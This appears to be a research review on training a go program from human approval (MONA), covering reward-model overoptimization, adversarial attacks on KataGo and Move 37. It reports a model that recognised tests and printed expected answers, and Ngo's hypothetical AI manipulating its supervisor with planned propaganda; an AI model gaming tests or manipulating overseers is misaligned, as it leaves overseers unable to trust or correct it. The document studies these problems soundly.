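| Distance d at the peak | α / (2β) | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gain at the peak | α² / (4β) | β · e^(α/β − 1) |
| Distance at which the gain is gone | twice the peak distance | e ≈ 2.7 times the peak distance |

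In an invented example of best-of-n with α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain peaks at 1 when d = 2. This is a KL divergence of 4, which corresponds to choosing from about 147 answers. At d = 4 the gain is back to zero, although the proxy's score is higher than it was at d = 2. In a similar example for reinforcement learning, with α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gain peaks at 1.8 when d = 4.5, a KL divergence of about 20.

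At small distances, the best-of-n curve is close to αd, so the gain grows with the square root of the divergence. The simple selection model predicts the same growth for large n, because m(n) grows roughly as √(2 log n). The β term measures how far the actual gain falls below that model's prediction as selection gets stronger.

Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the answers and to over-optimize them. But the proxy and gold scores were related similarly in both methods, so KL divergence isn't a reliable way to compare them. Larger policies performed better overall but gained less from optimization, and they peaked at a similar KL divergence. Using a larger go network would probably not prevent over-optimization against an amateur evaluator either.

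In this experiment, adding a penalty for KL divergence during reinforcement learning raised the proxy score that the policy could reach at a given divergence, but did not measurably improve the gold score. The penalty can still stop a policy from moving too far from its starting point.

### Later tests and the value of more ratings

Some newer methods train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found over-optimization in these methods too. The 2022 curve for reinforcement learning fitted their win rates, as judged by GPT-4, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. Correcting for answer length, a simple feature that preference training can exploit, did not remove the over-optimization and may have made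 it worse. In go, correcting one known bias in an evaluator might still leave the program free to exploit others.

Gao and colleagues had not found a clear rule for how the curves depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They model the possible answers as independent normal draws with standard deviation σ, and prove that M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K limit the gain to

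gain ≤ σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

where p is the chance that any given answer is a candidate for the current prompt. There are two separate limits here. A policy that stays close to its starting point can't select very strongly, which gives the limit from K. And M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, so the data can't help anyone choose an answer better than the best of those. The second limit grows only with the logarithm of the data.

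To test the prediction, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They increased the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached for each proxy with up to 8,192 answers. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for a curve in √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M.

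The experiment is strong evidence that extra data brings steeply diminishing returns, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. A curve in log M explained 99.0% of the variation for the smallest proxy, and fitted slightly better than the proposed formula when the researchers added noise to the preferences. For the larger proxies without noise, the proposed formula fitted significantly better. A model supplied all the preferences, and the researchers left tests with human judges to future work.

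If the formula held for go, collecting more ratings from the amateur would help only slowly. At 2,880 comparisons a day, √(log M) would be only 26% higher after a hundred days than after one. The theory also suggests letting K grow roughly in line with log(pM), so a hundred times as many comparisons would justify about 4.6 more units of divergence per choice. Playing a move that the human-like policy plays 1% of the time adds that much divergence. These estimates are probably pessimistic for go, because the model treats every answer's quality as independent, while a go network can apply what it learns in one position to similar ones.

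The theory also assumes that the proxy makes ideal use of the data, giving each answer its expected quality in light of all the comparisons. If a policy maximizes such a proxy, its answers are on average no worse than the proxy predicts. The correction for unfamiliar moves above is a small example of the same idea. Aouad and colleagues mention earlier work in which pessimistic scores, or ensembles of reward models, reduced over-optimization. An experimenter could fit several networks to one amateur's ratings and mark down the moves on which they disagree. This would catch errors caused by too little data, but not mistakes that the amateur makes consistently.

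### Superhuman go programs that lose to amateurs

Even a much stronger evaluator can have large errors left to exploit. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues showed this in 2023 by training an opponent solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although human amateurs could easily beat the opponent.

In the most effective attack, the attacker lets KataGo build a connected loop of stones around a small group, then surrounds the loop from outside. KataGo treats the loop as safe until the stones can no longer be saved, and their capture decides the game. The attack also worked against other strong Go programs, and people could learn it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked with the researchers, won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program without a computer's help during play.

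Such rings seldom form when both players are trying to play well, so self-play gave KataGo few examples from which to correct its evaluation of them. Search didn't reliably correct the evaluation either. A network's accuracy in ordinary games is therefore a poor guide to its largest error in a deliberately constructed position.

A program trained with MONA would have less opportunity to find such errors than Wang and colleagues' attacker did. The attacker played against KataGo many times and learned from the results, while a program trained only on approval never learns which games it won. But a program that always chose the move KataGo values most would inherit KataGo's misjudgement of rings, and an opponent who knew about it could win. Anyone who claims that a program has become superhuman should also test it against opponents trained to find its weaknesses, because a program that normally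 beats the best players in ordinary games may still lose to an informed amateur.

Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences in 2024. They trained KataGo on hand-constructed examples of the attack, trained it repeatedly against new attackers, and replaced its network with one of a different design. Some of the defences stopped the known attacks, but none withstood new attackers trained against the defended program. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the ring. If an experimenter corrected an amateur evaluator's overrated moves one at a time, a program trained on the amateur's judgement might likewise find similar overrated moves that the corrections had missed.

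### MONA with imperfect approval

MONA does not prevent a program from exploiting an overrated move. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish *multi-step reward hacking*, which takes at least two steps to obtain the undeserved reward, from *single-step reward hacking*, in which one undesired action gets a high reward. They prove that a program trained with MONA has an incentive to influence its current approval but not any later state or reward. Playing a move because the evaluator overrates it is single-step reward hacking, which they leave to other safeguards.

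The same thing happened in their programming experiment. Lindner told Filan that even with good tests, the model sometimes wrote code that recognized each test and printed the expected answer. He said this happened more under ordinary reinforcement learning than under MONA, and that the team discouraged it by penalizing long programs. He argued that hacks within one step are easier to detect and fix because the model has fewer ways to deceive its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step as large as an overseer can judge accurately. In go, each step is already a single move, and some moves are still too hard to judge.

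In the Camera Dropbox test of noisy approval, the team added random noise to the exact values of a policy that behaves as intended. Even with a lot of noise, the trained agent performed strongly without cheating at some horizon longer than one step. A longer horizon probably helps because it includes more of the real, noise-free reward.

This is encouraging if the evaluator's errors are random. But go players share misconceptions, and an amateur who overrates bold invasions will do so in thousands of positions. A small puzzle with random noise doesn't test for such systematic errors. Playing out a move's consequences before approving it would make approval more accurate, but it can also bring back multi-step exploitation, as it did in the loan experiment.

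Heath's learned approval used two classifiers, subtracting the predicted probability that an action belonged to cheating from the predicted probability that it belonged to intended behaviour. None of the tested versions brought back frequent cheating, but the best run reached 11.9% intended behaviour, only slightly above the 7.7% under ordinary reinforcement learning, where the program cheated almost all the time.

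The result is weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe, because a program that usually fails to finish the puzzle has not become good at either solving it or cheating. Heath's runs were also short, and over-optimization is a problem of long training. To find out whether the classifiers had exploitable errors, someone would have to train against them until the program reliably obtained high approval, then check how often that approval was deserved.

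### Exploiting an imagined future

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argued in 2020 that myopic training doesn't remove the incentive for long-term manipulation, because the person giving approval has to imagine the long term. In a version of his argument that Filan put to Lindner, an AI writes a novel one paragraph at a time, and a supervisor approves each paragraph according to how well the finished book is likely to do. The AI plans to fill the book with pro-AI propaganda. The supervisor reads the first paragraph, imagines the rest, and is either persuaded by the imagined propaganda or expects the book to sell. The first paragraph then earns high approval because of a harmful plan that the AI has not yet carried out.

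Ngo thought that a supervisor who predicts the future too vaguely to be fooled by the propaganda would probably also predict it too vaguely to reward a good plan that depends on details. Predictions detailed enough to reward that plan might also reproduce the manipulation. He thought the loss of ability would be large. AlphaGo's training needed only a rule for who had won, whereas a supervisor giving approval would have had to understand the advantages of AlphaGo's moves in advance. Ngo thought this could have delayed AlphaGo by years or decades.

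He also pointed out that any approval function can be turned into an ordinary reward that favours the same actions. If M(s, a) is the approval for action a in state s, and s′ is the state that follows, the reward without a discount is

R = M(s, a) − max M(s′, a′)

Suppose the evaluator rates a move in Go at 0.65 but, after the opponent's reply, rates the program's best continuation at only 0.30. The equivalent reward for the overrated move is the difference, 0.35. A program trained on approval behaves as if it had earned those 0.35 points, although the evaluator only changed its assessment.

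Lindner accepted that a policy that exploits the supervisor's imagination could be optimal even under myopic training, but replied that training is unlikely to find it. Training changes a model in small steps, each of which has to increase approval, and the early stages of a manipulative plan will usually look strange to a person and score lower than ordinary good work. He thought Ngo started with a model that was already planning to deceive its supervisor, when the question is how training would produce one.

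Filan was not fully convinced. He imagined an AI that accidentally makes a slightly intoxicating chemical. Its supervisor expects to feel pleasantly woozy and give a good rating later, so the supervisor gives a good rating now. Each slightly stronger chemical then earns a little more approval, and training can reach the bad outcome in small steps. Filan called the example unrealistic, but Lindner did not object to its logic. Lindner said the future reward was leaking into the approval, and how often this happens depends on how the approval is constructed.

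They agreed that the danger comes from a supervisor who correctly predicts a high reward but not how the AI will get it. A supervisor who doesn't foresee the high reward won't approve the plan, and neither will one who sees that the reward comes from something bad. Lindner thought a person thinking a plan through was unlikely to predict the reward without seeing how the AI would get it, but conceded that a prediction market could.

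Similar half-understanding is common in go, though there the evaluator also gets the result wrong. An amateur may read six moves ahead, see an invasion succeed, and miss the refutation on the seventh. If the program tries such an invasion during training, the high rating will make similar moves more likely, even if the program never planned to deceive anyone. Lindner's point about small steps is little help here, because a single move is enough to earn the undeserved approval.

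Such errors are easy to detect in Go. An experimenter can record the evaluator's rating after each of the program's moves and see how the ratings change during the game. They should tend to rise if the program is playing better than the evaluator expected, but will tend to fall if it is exploiting errors, as the evaluator sees what the moves led to. The experimenter can use these records to decide when to stop training, but using them to adjust the approval would mean training on outcomes again.

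## An amateur as evaluator

The more accurately an amateur judges positions, the fewer errors a program can exploit. Ratings give a rough idea of the accuracy needed. By the earlier estimate, a 5-dan amateur wins about 7% of games against a European professional, while another professional would win 50%. The amateur therefore loses 43 percentage points of winning chance per game, or an average of 0.43 points per move over 100 moves.

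That average could describe a player who loses a little on every move, or one who plays 96 moves like a professional and loses about 11 percentage points on each of the other four. The second player would be a useful evaluator if they recognised the four mistakes when shown the alternatives. The first would have to distinguish between moves that differ by less than half a percentage point, and a program can't learn that skill from a person who lacks it.

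### What amateurs misjudge

In the 1970s and 1980s, the psychologist Dennis Holding studied how club players evaluate chess positions and found that stronger players were more accurate. He and a colleague also had players rate positions they had reached by following a line of moves in their heads, and rate the same positions on a board. The two ratings agreed more closely for stronger players. Weaker players therefore lose accuracy both when they imagine a position and when they rate it. A program that shows the amateur each candidate position on a board removes the first problem, which is one reason to expect people to judge moves better than they play.

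In 2016, Ashton Anderson, Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan examined a large database of online chess games that had reached positions with so few pieces that a computer could look up the result of perfect play. The difficulty of the position predicted mistakes much better than the player's rating or remaining time. In some positions, stronger players even made more mistakes than weaker ones. These were errors in play, not in stated judgement, but if judgement follows the same pattern, an evaluator a few grades stronger would still misjudge many of the same positions.

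Chess players also make larger mistakes, as measured by a computer, when one side is well ahead. They may see the differences between moves less clearly in such positions, or they may sensibly take risks when they are losing. An evaluator fitted to their choices could therefore treat a desperate gamble as a move they consider sound. Asking them to rate the move would avoid this error.

This evidence suggests that 5-dan go players' errors will cluster in particular kinds of position, where a program can exploit them repeatedly. It doesn't show how often these players make errors.

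### Teaching a program to bowl

The best-known case of people training an agent to outscore them is *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017), in which nine people trained an agent to play the Atari game Bowling. The agent could do nothing, move up, move down or bowl, and could make the ball spin once on its way to the pins. Each trainer first played two games and practised giving feedback for ten minutes. They then trained a new agent for fifteen minutes by the TAMER method, signalling how well it was doing.

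Six of the nine agents outscored their trainers, and the other three matched theirs. On average, the agents passed the trainers' average score after seven minutes and a professional game tester's score after fifteen. Two standard reinforcement learning methods learned nothing useful in the same time.

The average scores are more convincing than the count of six out of nine, which is weak evidence by itself. If each agent had an even chance of beating its trainer, six or more of the nine would do so in about a quarter of such experiments. Two games also give only a rough measure of how well somebody bowls.

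The evaluators were human and the agent had only four actions to choose from, so there was no hidden expertise in its candidates. But part of the agent's advantage over its trainers was probably physical. A trainer may know exactly when to release the ball and still press the button a moment late. Warnell and colleagues suggest that feedback works well when a task is hard to perform but easy to criticise. A Go program would not have this physical advantage, because anyone can place a stone where they want it.

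The trainers also saw the results, and they tended to wait until the pins had fallen before giving feedback. The system credited each signal to the agent's actions over roughly the previous four seconds. A scheme that put less weight on the earlier actions worked worse, probably because it gave the throw less credit. If a whole throw counts as one step, the fallen pins are an immediate reward and MONA would allow them. But the agent chose a new action about 20 times a second, and the feedback on earlier actions depended on a real outcome that came later. The experiment shows that people can teach a skill they haven't mastered, but not that they can foresee which action will work.

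### One amateur and two chess computers

Ingo Althöfer, a German mathematician and chess amateur, tested judgement without training a program. *The "Dreihirn"* (Althöfer, 1985) describes a team, later called 3-Hirn (German for "three-brain"), made up of two chess computers and one person. Each computer proposed a move, and Althöfer chose between them. He could never play a move of his own, so if the computers agreed, he had to play their move.

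Whittington (1996), in *AEGON news 2*, lists the team's results over a decade in which Althöfer's own rating was around 1900 to 1950. The last column here is the team's rating minus the stronger program's.

| Year | Ratings of the programs | Opponents | Games | Team's rating | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1985 | 1500 and 1500 | Club players | 20 | 1720 | 220 |
| 1987 | 1800 and 1800 | Strong club players | 20 | 2100 | 300 |
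| 1989 | 1960 and 2090 | An international master rated 2400 | 8 | 2250 | 160 |
| 1992 | 2230 and 2260 | Masters and computers | 25 | 2500 | 240 |
| 1993 | 2250 and 2260 | AEGON tournament | 6 | 2400 | 140 |
| 1994 | 2230 and 2260 | Clodra tournament | 6 | 2550 | 290 |
| 1995 | 2450 and 2390 | Grandmaster Lutz, rated 2575 | 8 | 2525 | 75 |

The 1987 result is the most informative because neither Althöfer's skill nor the programs' can explain it alone. He was stronger than both programs, yet the team played at least 150 points better than he did and 300 better than they did. In 1985, his good judgement could not make up for the programs' poor candidate moves. The team played better than its programs but worse than Althöfer, and lost 13 of its 20 games.

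In later years the programs accounted for more of the team's strength. The 1992 team was about 575 points stronger than Althöfer. The better program alone was 335 points stronger than he was, and the combination added the other 240. By 1995 the program's lead over him was 525 points, and the combination added only 75.

Whittington warns that the samples are small. Without draws, chance would typically shift a rating by about 120 points over eight games and about 80 over twenty, and draws would reduce these figures. The average gain over the stronger program, weighted by the number of games, is about 220 points, with a typical chance error of around 40. The gain is therefore almost certainly real, though its size in any one year is uncertain.

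The team went on to beat even stronger players. Althöfer's *Multiple Choice Systems for Decision Support* reports that it beat grandmaster Timoshchenko 4½–3½ in 1996, with a single program that offered its two best moves. In the last match, in 1997, two programs each offered a list of moves, a version Althöfer (1998) calls List-3-Hirn. The team beat Artur Yusupov, Germany's top-ranked player, 5–3 at shuffle chess, which varies the starting position of the pieces. Althöfer then wanted to play someone in the world's top ten but found no opponent.

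The two programs proposed the same move about 60% of the time, so in a game of 40 moves Althöfer would have chosen between them about 16 times. A gain of 240 points raises the expected score against an equal opponent from 50% to 80%, so each choice added nearly 2 percentage points on average. An amateur some 300 points weaker than the programs could apparently improve on their play by that much with each choice.

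Some of the gain came from other things he did. He decided how long the programs should think, giving them more time in tactical positions, and he preferred complicated positions against people and quiet ones against computers. A useful control would have been a team that used the same programs and managed the clock the same way but picked its moves by coin toss. The published results don't include one.

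Althöfer attributes the success to a division of labour in which the programs prevented simple tactical errors and he supplied long-term plans. In a 1994 game he reported, the team had a very bad position against another program, and he chose two modest pawn moves that eventually led to a counterattack and a win. He thought most chess computers would have lost from that position.

A loss from the first experiment shows both ways the arrangement could fail. At move 25, neither program proposed a rook move that would have won directly. Three moves later, Althöfer misjudged the programs' candidates. One program suggested a queen move that would have left the position unclear, but he chose the other's knight move because he had missed a queen sacrifice that threatened mate.

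He chose each move before he knew how the game would end, so the actual outcome could not influence his choices. In that respect 3-Hirn is a better model of MONA than the bowling experiment. But he usually compared two moves that strong programs had already checked. A program that maximized his ratings over every legal move would have found many more moves like the losing knight move. His results support using an amateur to choose among good candidates, but provide much less evidence about using an amateur as the only source of guidance.

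### Chess puzzles and a weaker teacher

At OpenAI, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the amateur with a small language model. They first trained it on tasks with correct answers, then had it label new examples. A much larger model learned from those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they also trained the large model on correct answers. The share of the gap recovered is

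(student's score − teacher's score) / (score with correct answers − teacher's score)

If the teacher solves 40% of chess puzzles, the student solves 56%, and a student trained on correct solutions solves 80%, the first student has recovered 40% of the gap.

On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when it learned from a model at the level of GPT-2. Results were less encouraging on chess puzzles, in which the model had to find the best move. *Explanation, Debate, Align* (2024) reports that the student recovered a high share of the gap when it was only slightly stronger than its teacher, but that this share fell as the difference in strength grew. It contrasts this with language tasks, where larger students generally recovered more.

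Bootstrapping worked best for chess. In this method, the weak model trains a slightly stronger one, which trains a stronger one still, so the gap in strength between trainer and trainee is small at each step.

The experiments used no human evaluator, and the teacher had itself learned from true answers. The student's extra strength came mainly from what it already knew. Burns and colleagues say the teacher only needs to draw out existing abilities, not teach new ones. They also warn that this may be artificially easy in their experiments, because the large models had read text by people who could do the tasks well. A go program that starts from random play has no such knowledge to draw out.

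Later work has mostly tried to use the teacher's labels more selectively. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), the strong model uses its own answers on questions it probably knows and corrected versions of the teacher's labels on the rest, which improved results on language tasks. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves that, in its theoretical framework, briefly training a strong model on weak labels doesn't converge on the truth as the amount of data grows, because the model's earlier training and the weak labels are both biased and combining them generally doesn't cancel the bias. Training on more games judged by the same amateur would have the same problem.

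In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to predict, from the teacher's internal activity, whether the teacher's answer was right. They then kept only the answers the network rated most likely to be right. With a teacher of 0.6 billion parameters, 95% of the answers they kept for chess puzzles were correct. Across chess, mathematics and general knowledge, students trained on the filtered answers often did about as well as students trained on correct ones.

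However, the filter had learned from puzzles with known solutions. An experimenter could also train a filter to spot which of an amateur's go ratings to trust, but would first need a stronger program or game results to check the ratings against. The filtered ratings would then contain knowledge the amateur doesn't have.

The general-knowledge results also depend heavily on how success is measured. One student with 13 billion parameters scored 73.8% before training, while its teacher scored 43.1%. Training on the teacher's unfiltered labels raised the student's score to 74.7%, and training on correct answers raised it to 81.2%. The student trained on the teacher's labels therefore recovered 83% of the gap between the teacher's score and 81.2%. Uzunoğlu and colleagues instead measured the gap from the student's score before training, which gives 12%. The go experiment should report both figures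 if its program starts with any knowledge of the game.

### The nearest experiment to Filan's

When Filan jokingly asked whether DeepMind would spend $500 million retraining AlphaGo with MONA, Lindner said that was probably not the right thing to do then. Of the experiments discussed here, the 2026 chess study by Narayanan and colleagues is the closest to the one Filan proposed.

The study already includes the central program of Filan's experiment, in chess instead of go, because one of its settings was the greedy policy on a frozen human value function.

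The team wanted to find the best way to help a human player, so they compared this program with Stockfish and reported win rates in simulated games. Those win rates don't give the program a rating against independent opponents. The evaluator also predicted game results, so the study can't test whether people judge moves better than they play them.

The trial with real players was narrower still, testing only one chosen move per game. The team used positions with large predicted differences because ordinary positions might have required tens of thousands of games. The researchers published their code, so someone could let the 1600-rated value function choose every move and play the resulting program against opponents of known strength. This first version of the experiment would take little work.

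### What a decisive run would need

To build the evaluator, the experimenter should fit a value function only to games between 5-dan players. The experimenter should then check the function's calibration and use play-outs by imitators of 5-dan players to check how well it ranks the moves within a position.

Testing Lindner's claim requires a second evaluator, fitted to what amateurs say about moves. KataGo's human-trained network could help build the first evaluator, but the program in training should not start from a copy of that network, because the network also learned from stronger players.

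The experimenter would then freeze each evaluator and run several versions of the program:

| Version | How it chooses or learns | Reason to include it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation | Plays a 5-dan player's most probable move | Measures the gain from removing occasional slips |
| No look-ahead | Plays the highest-rated legal move | Measures what the amateur's judgement adds |
| Shortlist | Plays the highest-rated of the ten most probable moves | Tests whether overrated, unusual moves do the damage |
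| Look-ahead | Searches 2, 10 or 50 moves ahead | Measures how far search can correct the judgement |
| Refitting | Retrains the evaluator on the program's searches | Shows what happens when the evaluator can improve |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | Learns from wins and losses | Shows how much strength approval gives up |

The shortlist resembles 3-Hirn, except that the candidates come from a model of amateurs. If the version with the shortlist beats the version that considers every move, the evaluator is probably overrating moves that amateurs rarely play.

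One set of look-ahead and refitting runs should use the evaluator's estimate for every position, including finished ones, and another should use the true score for finished positions. Comparing the two would separate the effect of real results from that of the amateur's judgement.

A test of look-ahead also needs a control with a much weaker evaluator, perhaps one fitted to the judgements of 10-kyu players. If a 50-move search brings both programs to the same strength, that strength comes mainly from the search rather than the 5-dan player's judgement. A large difference in strength would show that the quality of the judgement still matters.

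Every version should then play rated matches against opponents that had no part in its training. These should include 5-dan humans, professionals and programs of a different design, because a program that imitates amateurs may share the evaluator's blind spots and fail to exploit the resulting mistakes. With 400 games against an equal opponent, the typical error is about 17 Elo points, a small fraction of one amateur rank. The error rises to about 40 points against an opponent that the program beats 95% of the time, so the opponents should span a range of strengths. The versions that involve training should also be trained several times from different random starting points, since one lucky run could look like a real advantage.

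Ratings won't show whether the program has found good moves that its evaluator would not have played. To test this, the experimenter could collect the program's moves to which the 5-dan imitator assigned a probability below 1%, and use a much stronger program to pick out the good ones. Amateurs who hadn't seen the games would rate these moves, first on sight and then after a play-out. The experimenter would mix in bad moves that were equally unusual, so that the amateurs couldn't identify the good ones just by how surprising they were.

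## A top professional as evaluator

A top professional misjudges fewer moves than a 5-dan amateur, so a program trained on a professional's ratings should get better guidance in most positions. But professionals have all learned much the same rules about what a good move looks like, so they may all give a low rating to a good move that breaks those rules. Filan and Lindner discussed the best-known example, the 37th move of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol.

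### Move 37

The game took place in Seoul on 10 March 2016. AlphaGo had won the first game and was playing Black. Lee had a white stone on the right side of the board, on the fourth line from the edge. AlphaGo placed a stone diagonally next to it, on the side nearer the centre. Go players call this a *shoulder hit*. It presses the opponent's stone towards the edge and limits how far the opponent can expand.

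*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes an interview in which David Silver of the AlphaGo team says that players learn from a very young age to play shoulder hits only on the third or fourth line. AlphaGo played this one on the fifth. The usual objection is that playing so far from the edge lets the opponent take a wide strip of territory there, which is worth more than the influence gained in the centre.

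*Stonefight at the Goke Corral* (2016), a blog post from the day after the game, describes the play. AlphaGo played at P10 (column P, row 10). Lee could have replied at Q10 to extend along the fourth line, but AlphaGo's stone also affected the centre and the upper side, and he felt he had to defend there with P11. Late in the game he was forced back two lines on the right, to S10 through S7.

Lee was away from the table when AlphaGo played the move. Filan, who had watched the video, told Lindner that Lee came back and thought hard, and didn't seem to think the move had made the game easier for him. Dean (2026), in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, says Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply, while Bailey (2017), in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, says he took 15. Each player had two hours before overtime, so Lee spent at least a tenth of that time on this reply.

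According to Dean, the commentators said almost unanimously that no human would play the move. One of them said, "I think we're seeing an original move", while checking his screens for a mistake, according to a 2019 Barbican Centre exhibition page. Lucas Baker was explaining the game to colleagues in DeepMind's London office. Marc Lanctot, who was in the room, told Dharna and colleagues that Baker was taken aback and paused, then tried to work out why AlphaGo had chosen the move. The group spent the next hour or two discussing what AlphaGo's plan might be.

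Later accounts describe a harsher first verdict. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, writes that professional commentators initially thought the move was a mistake, and Farquhar and colleagues write that it "initially appeared to be a blunder". But "mistake" could mean either a bad move or a misplaced stone. Silver recalls that players wondered whether the person placing AlphaGo's stones had put one in the wrong spot, and the commentator who checked his screens seems to have had a similar suspicion. Someone who suspects a copying error finds the move very unlikely but hasn't yet judged whether it is bad, so the accounts of those first minutes are better evidence of surprise than of rejection.

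Praise came after AlphaGo had won. According to the British Go Association, the American professional Michael Redmond said AlphaGo had played some innovative and dangerous-looking moves but managed to make them work. Lee later said he had thought of AlphaGo as a calculator of probabilities until he saw this move, and that it was surely creative. MONA couldn't use either statement as approval, because both men knew how the game had ended.

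### Was it a good move?

Hassabis calls Move 37 decisive because about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place to win the game. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* disagrees, citing an expert commentary that judged Lee to be ahead for several stretches after the move. In the last quarter of the game, Lee had only a minute for each move. He seemed to stumble for lack of time, and he lost after move 211.

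The professionals didn't agree on who was winning. Hassabis said after the game that AlphaGo had been confident from about the midway point, while the commentators couldn't tell who was ahead, as the American Go E-Journal reported. Lee's assessment was closer to AlphaGo's. He told the press that he had never felt he was leading, according to Trusted Reviews' *Google DeepMind AI makes it 2-0 against Go master*. He may have been less sure during the game than he was after losing it. But if he judged the position better than the commentators, it matters a great deal which professional supplies the ratings.

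Winning a game of 211 moves is weak evidence that any single move was good. Analysis by an independent program is a better check. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that KataGo would have played one other exchange (a move and its reply) first, and then the same shoulder hit. Filan says that modern programs rate the move as correct, which isn't true of all AlphaGo's strange moves.

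KataGo's analysis also shows how strict the standard for a greedy policy is. A program that played KataGo's first choice would have started the other exchange on move 37 and played P10 on its next turn. A professional who understood the idea perfectly might also have rated another move slightly higher at that moment.

### One chance in 10,000

Fan Hui, who had lost to AlphaGo the previous autumn, says on the Barbican page that no experienced human would have played Move 37. He adds that AlphaGo calculated a one in 10,000 chance that a player would choose it.

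The estimate came from AlphaGo's human-trained network, so it describes strong players on the KGS server, not the world's best professionals. It is also so low that someone placing a stone at random on one of the roughly 325 points left empty after 36 moves would be about thirty times more likely to choose P10. Nobody can check such a small probability closely, because that would take tens of thousands of similar positions even if the network were perfectly accurate.

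More importantly, the figure describes how often people would choose the move, not how they would rate it if someone showed it to them. An evaluator fitted to records of play would have almost no examples of the move. Jacob and colleagues had about 73,000 professional games for their go network. If each game contained one opportunity like this, and professionals took it once in 10,000 times, there would be about seven examples. A winning rate estimated from seven games is typically off by 19 percentage points. Comparison training would do worse, since it would count all the other games as evidence against the shoulder hit.

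Filan's case for the professional therefore depends on asking professionals about moves, which takes time. If each rating took the 12 minutes Lee took, a professional could rate 40 moves in an eight-hour day, compared with the amateur's 2,880. Lee was choosing a reply rather than rating a move, but a professional who only glanced at Move 37 would probably have given a conventional verdict.

A low probability can also keep a program from considering a move. A shortlist of the ten moves humans are most likely to play would leave out P10, however highly the evaluator rated it. A penalty for KL divergence would strongly discourage P10, since playing it adds 9.2 to the divergence from the human policy in that position, twice as much as playing a move with a 1% probability.

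AlphaGo's search had to overcome the same obstacle. In the search formula given earlier, with c set to 1, the bonus for an untried move with this probability is only 0.004 after 1,600 simulations but reaches 0.1 after a million. Once the search tries such a move, whether it favours the move depends on the value network, which in AlphaGo had learned from self-play.

### Could approval have led to it?

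Farquhar and colleagues write that Move 37 would be "difficult, if not impossible, to achieve with MONA", because the foresight behind it surprised humans. They add that a human overseer could not have predicted how advantageous the move was.

An evaluator can be surprised by a move and still rate it highly, as Fan Hui did with the reply he had overlooked in his own game. The evaluator also doesn't need to know how large a move's advantage is, as long as they give that move the highest rating.

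Lindner expected a human expert's value function to rate Move 37 low because it was so different from what humans would do. Filan thought this was true of an amateur but not necessarily of a top player in March 2016. He pointed to how long Lee spent thinking and to the commentators, who seemed to him to understand the move fairly quickly once they saw it.

Lindner deferred to Filan's knowledge of go. He found it plausible that a policy trained on approval could learn Move 37 after all, especially if a group of experts debated the move before rating it. He thought the method might even advance people's understanding of go with a good enough evaluator, although he still expected it to miss some exceptionally good moves.

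Filan's evidence is weaker than his conclusion, as he partly acknowledged, because the commentators only declined to call the move a blunder. Most positions have many moves that a professional wouldn't call blunders, and only one of them can have the highest rating.

Suppose a position has 20 reasonable moves. Nineteen of them win 50% of the time and the other wins 51%. A professional would call none of them a blunder. If the professional's estimate of each move's win rate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the best move gets the highest rating only about 12% of the time. If the professional also marks that move down by 2 percentage points because it breaks a rule learned in childhood, the chance falls to about 2%.

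With these invented numbers, a program trained on professional approval would learn only a few of the good moves that look wrong to professionals. If the ratings were perfectly consistent, it would learn none of them, because the best move would always appear to be worth 49%.

Nobody asked Lee or the commentators to rate Move 37, and their reactions are compatible with a high rating or a middling one. We can't get those ratings now, because every professional knows the move and how the game ended. An experimenter could instead collect surprising moves from unpublished games between programs and ask professionals to rate them against the alternatives before seeing what followed. But professionals in 2026 have spent years studying with such programs, so we could not infer from their ratings what Lee's contemporaries would have said.

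### Openings that professionals had to see played out

Filan thought the clearest cases of moves professionals couldn't judge on sight came from the opening. Before AlphaGo, for example, professionals seldom invaded a corner early at its 3-3 point, which is on the third line from both edges. The invader gains a small territory in the corner, and the defender builds a wall facing the rest of the board. Most players thought the wall was worth more.

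AlphaGo's successors invaded early anyway. They often left out an exchange near the end of the textbook sequence. The exchange secured the corner but strengthened the opponent's wall, and without it the wall kept weaknesses that the invader could exploit later. Professionals had been right that the invasion was poor if both sides followed the textbook. Their value function, like the one that underrated move D in the earlier example, evaluated positions as if an expert would play the follow-up.

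A play-out of the kind Filan described can reverse such a verdict, as an invented example shows. Suppose a professional rates a conventional opening move at 0.50 and a new one at 0.44, because one reply seems to punish the new move. The program's first unexpected answer raises the new move's rating to 0.47, the second to 0.49 and the third to 0.52. A professional who stopped after the second answer would still prefer the conventional move.

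If the professional plays both sides in this play-out, the unexpected answers never appear and the rating stays at 0.44. AlphaGo's successors could supply those answers because they had learned from the results of millions of games. A program trained only on the professional's approval would have to find them by searching, and then rely on the professional to recognise each position as good once it was on the board.

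Even with ideal alpha-beta pruning, such a search needs about two trillion ratings to look ten moves ahead with 250 legal moves a turn. Considering only ten candidates a turn cuts this to about 200,000, which is easy for a network that imitates the professional. But the important answers are those the professional didn't think of, so a list of the ten most human-looking moves may omit them. A sensible compromise would be to consider more candidates for the program's own moves than for the opponent's.

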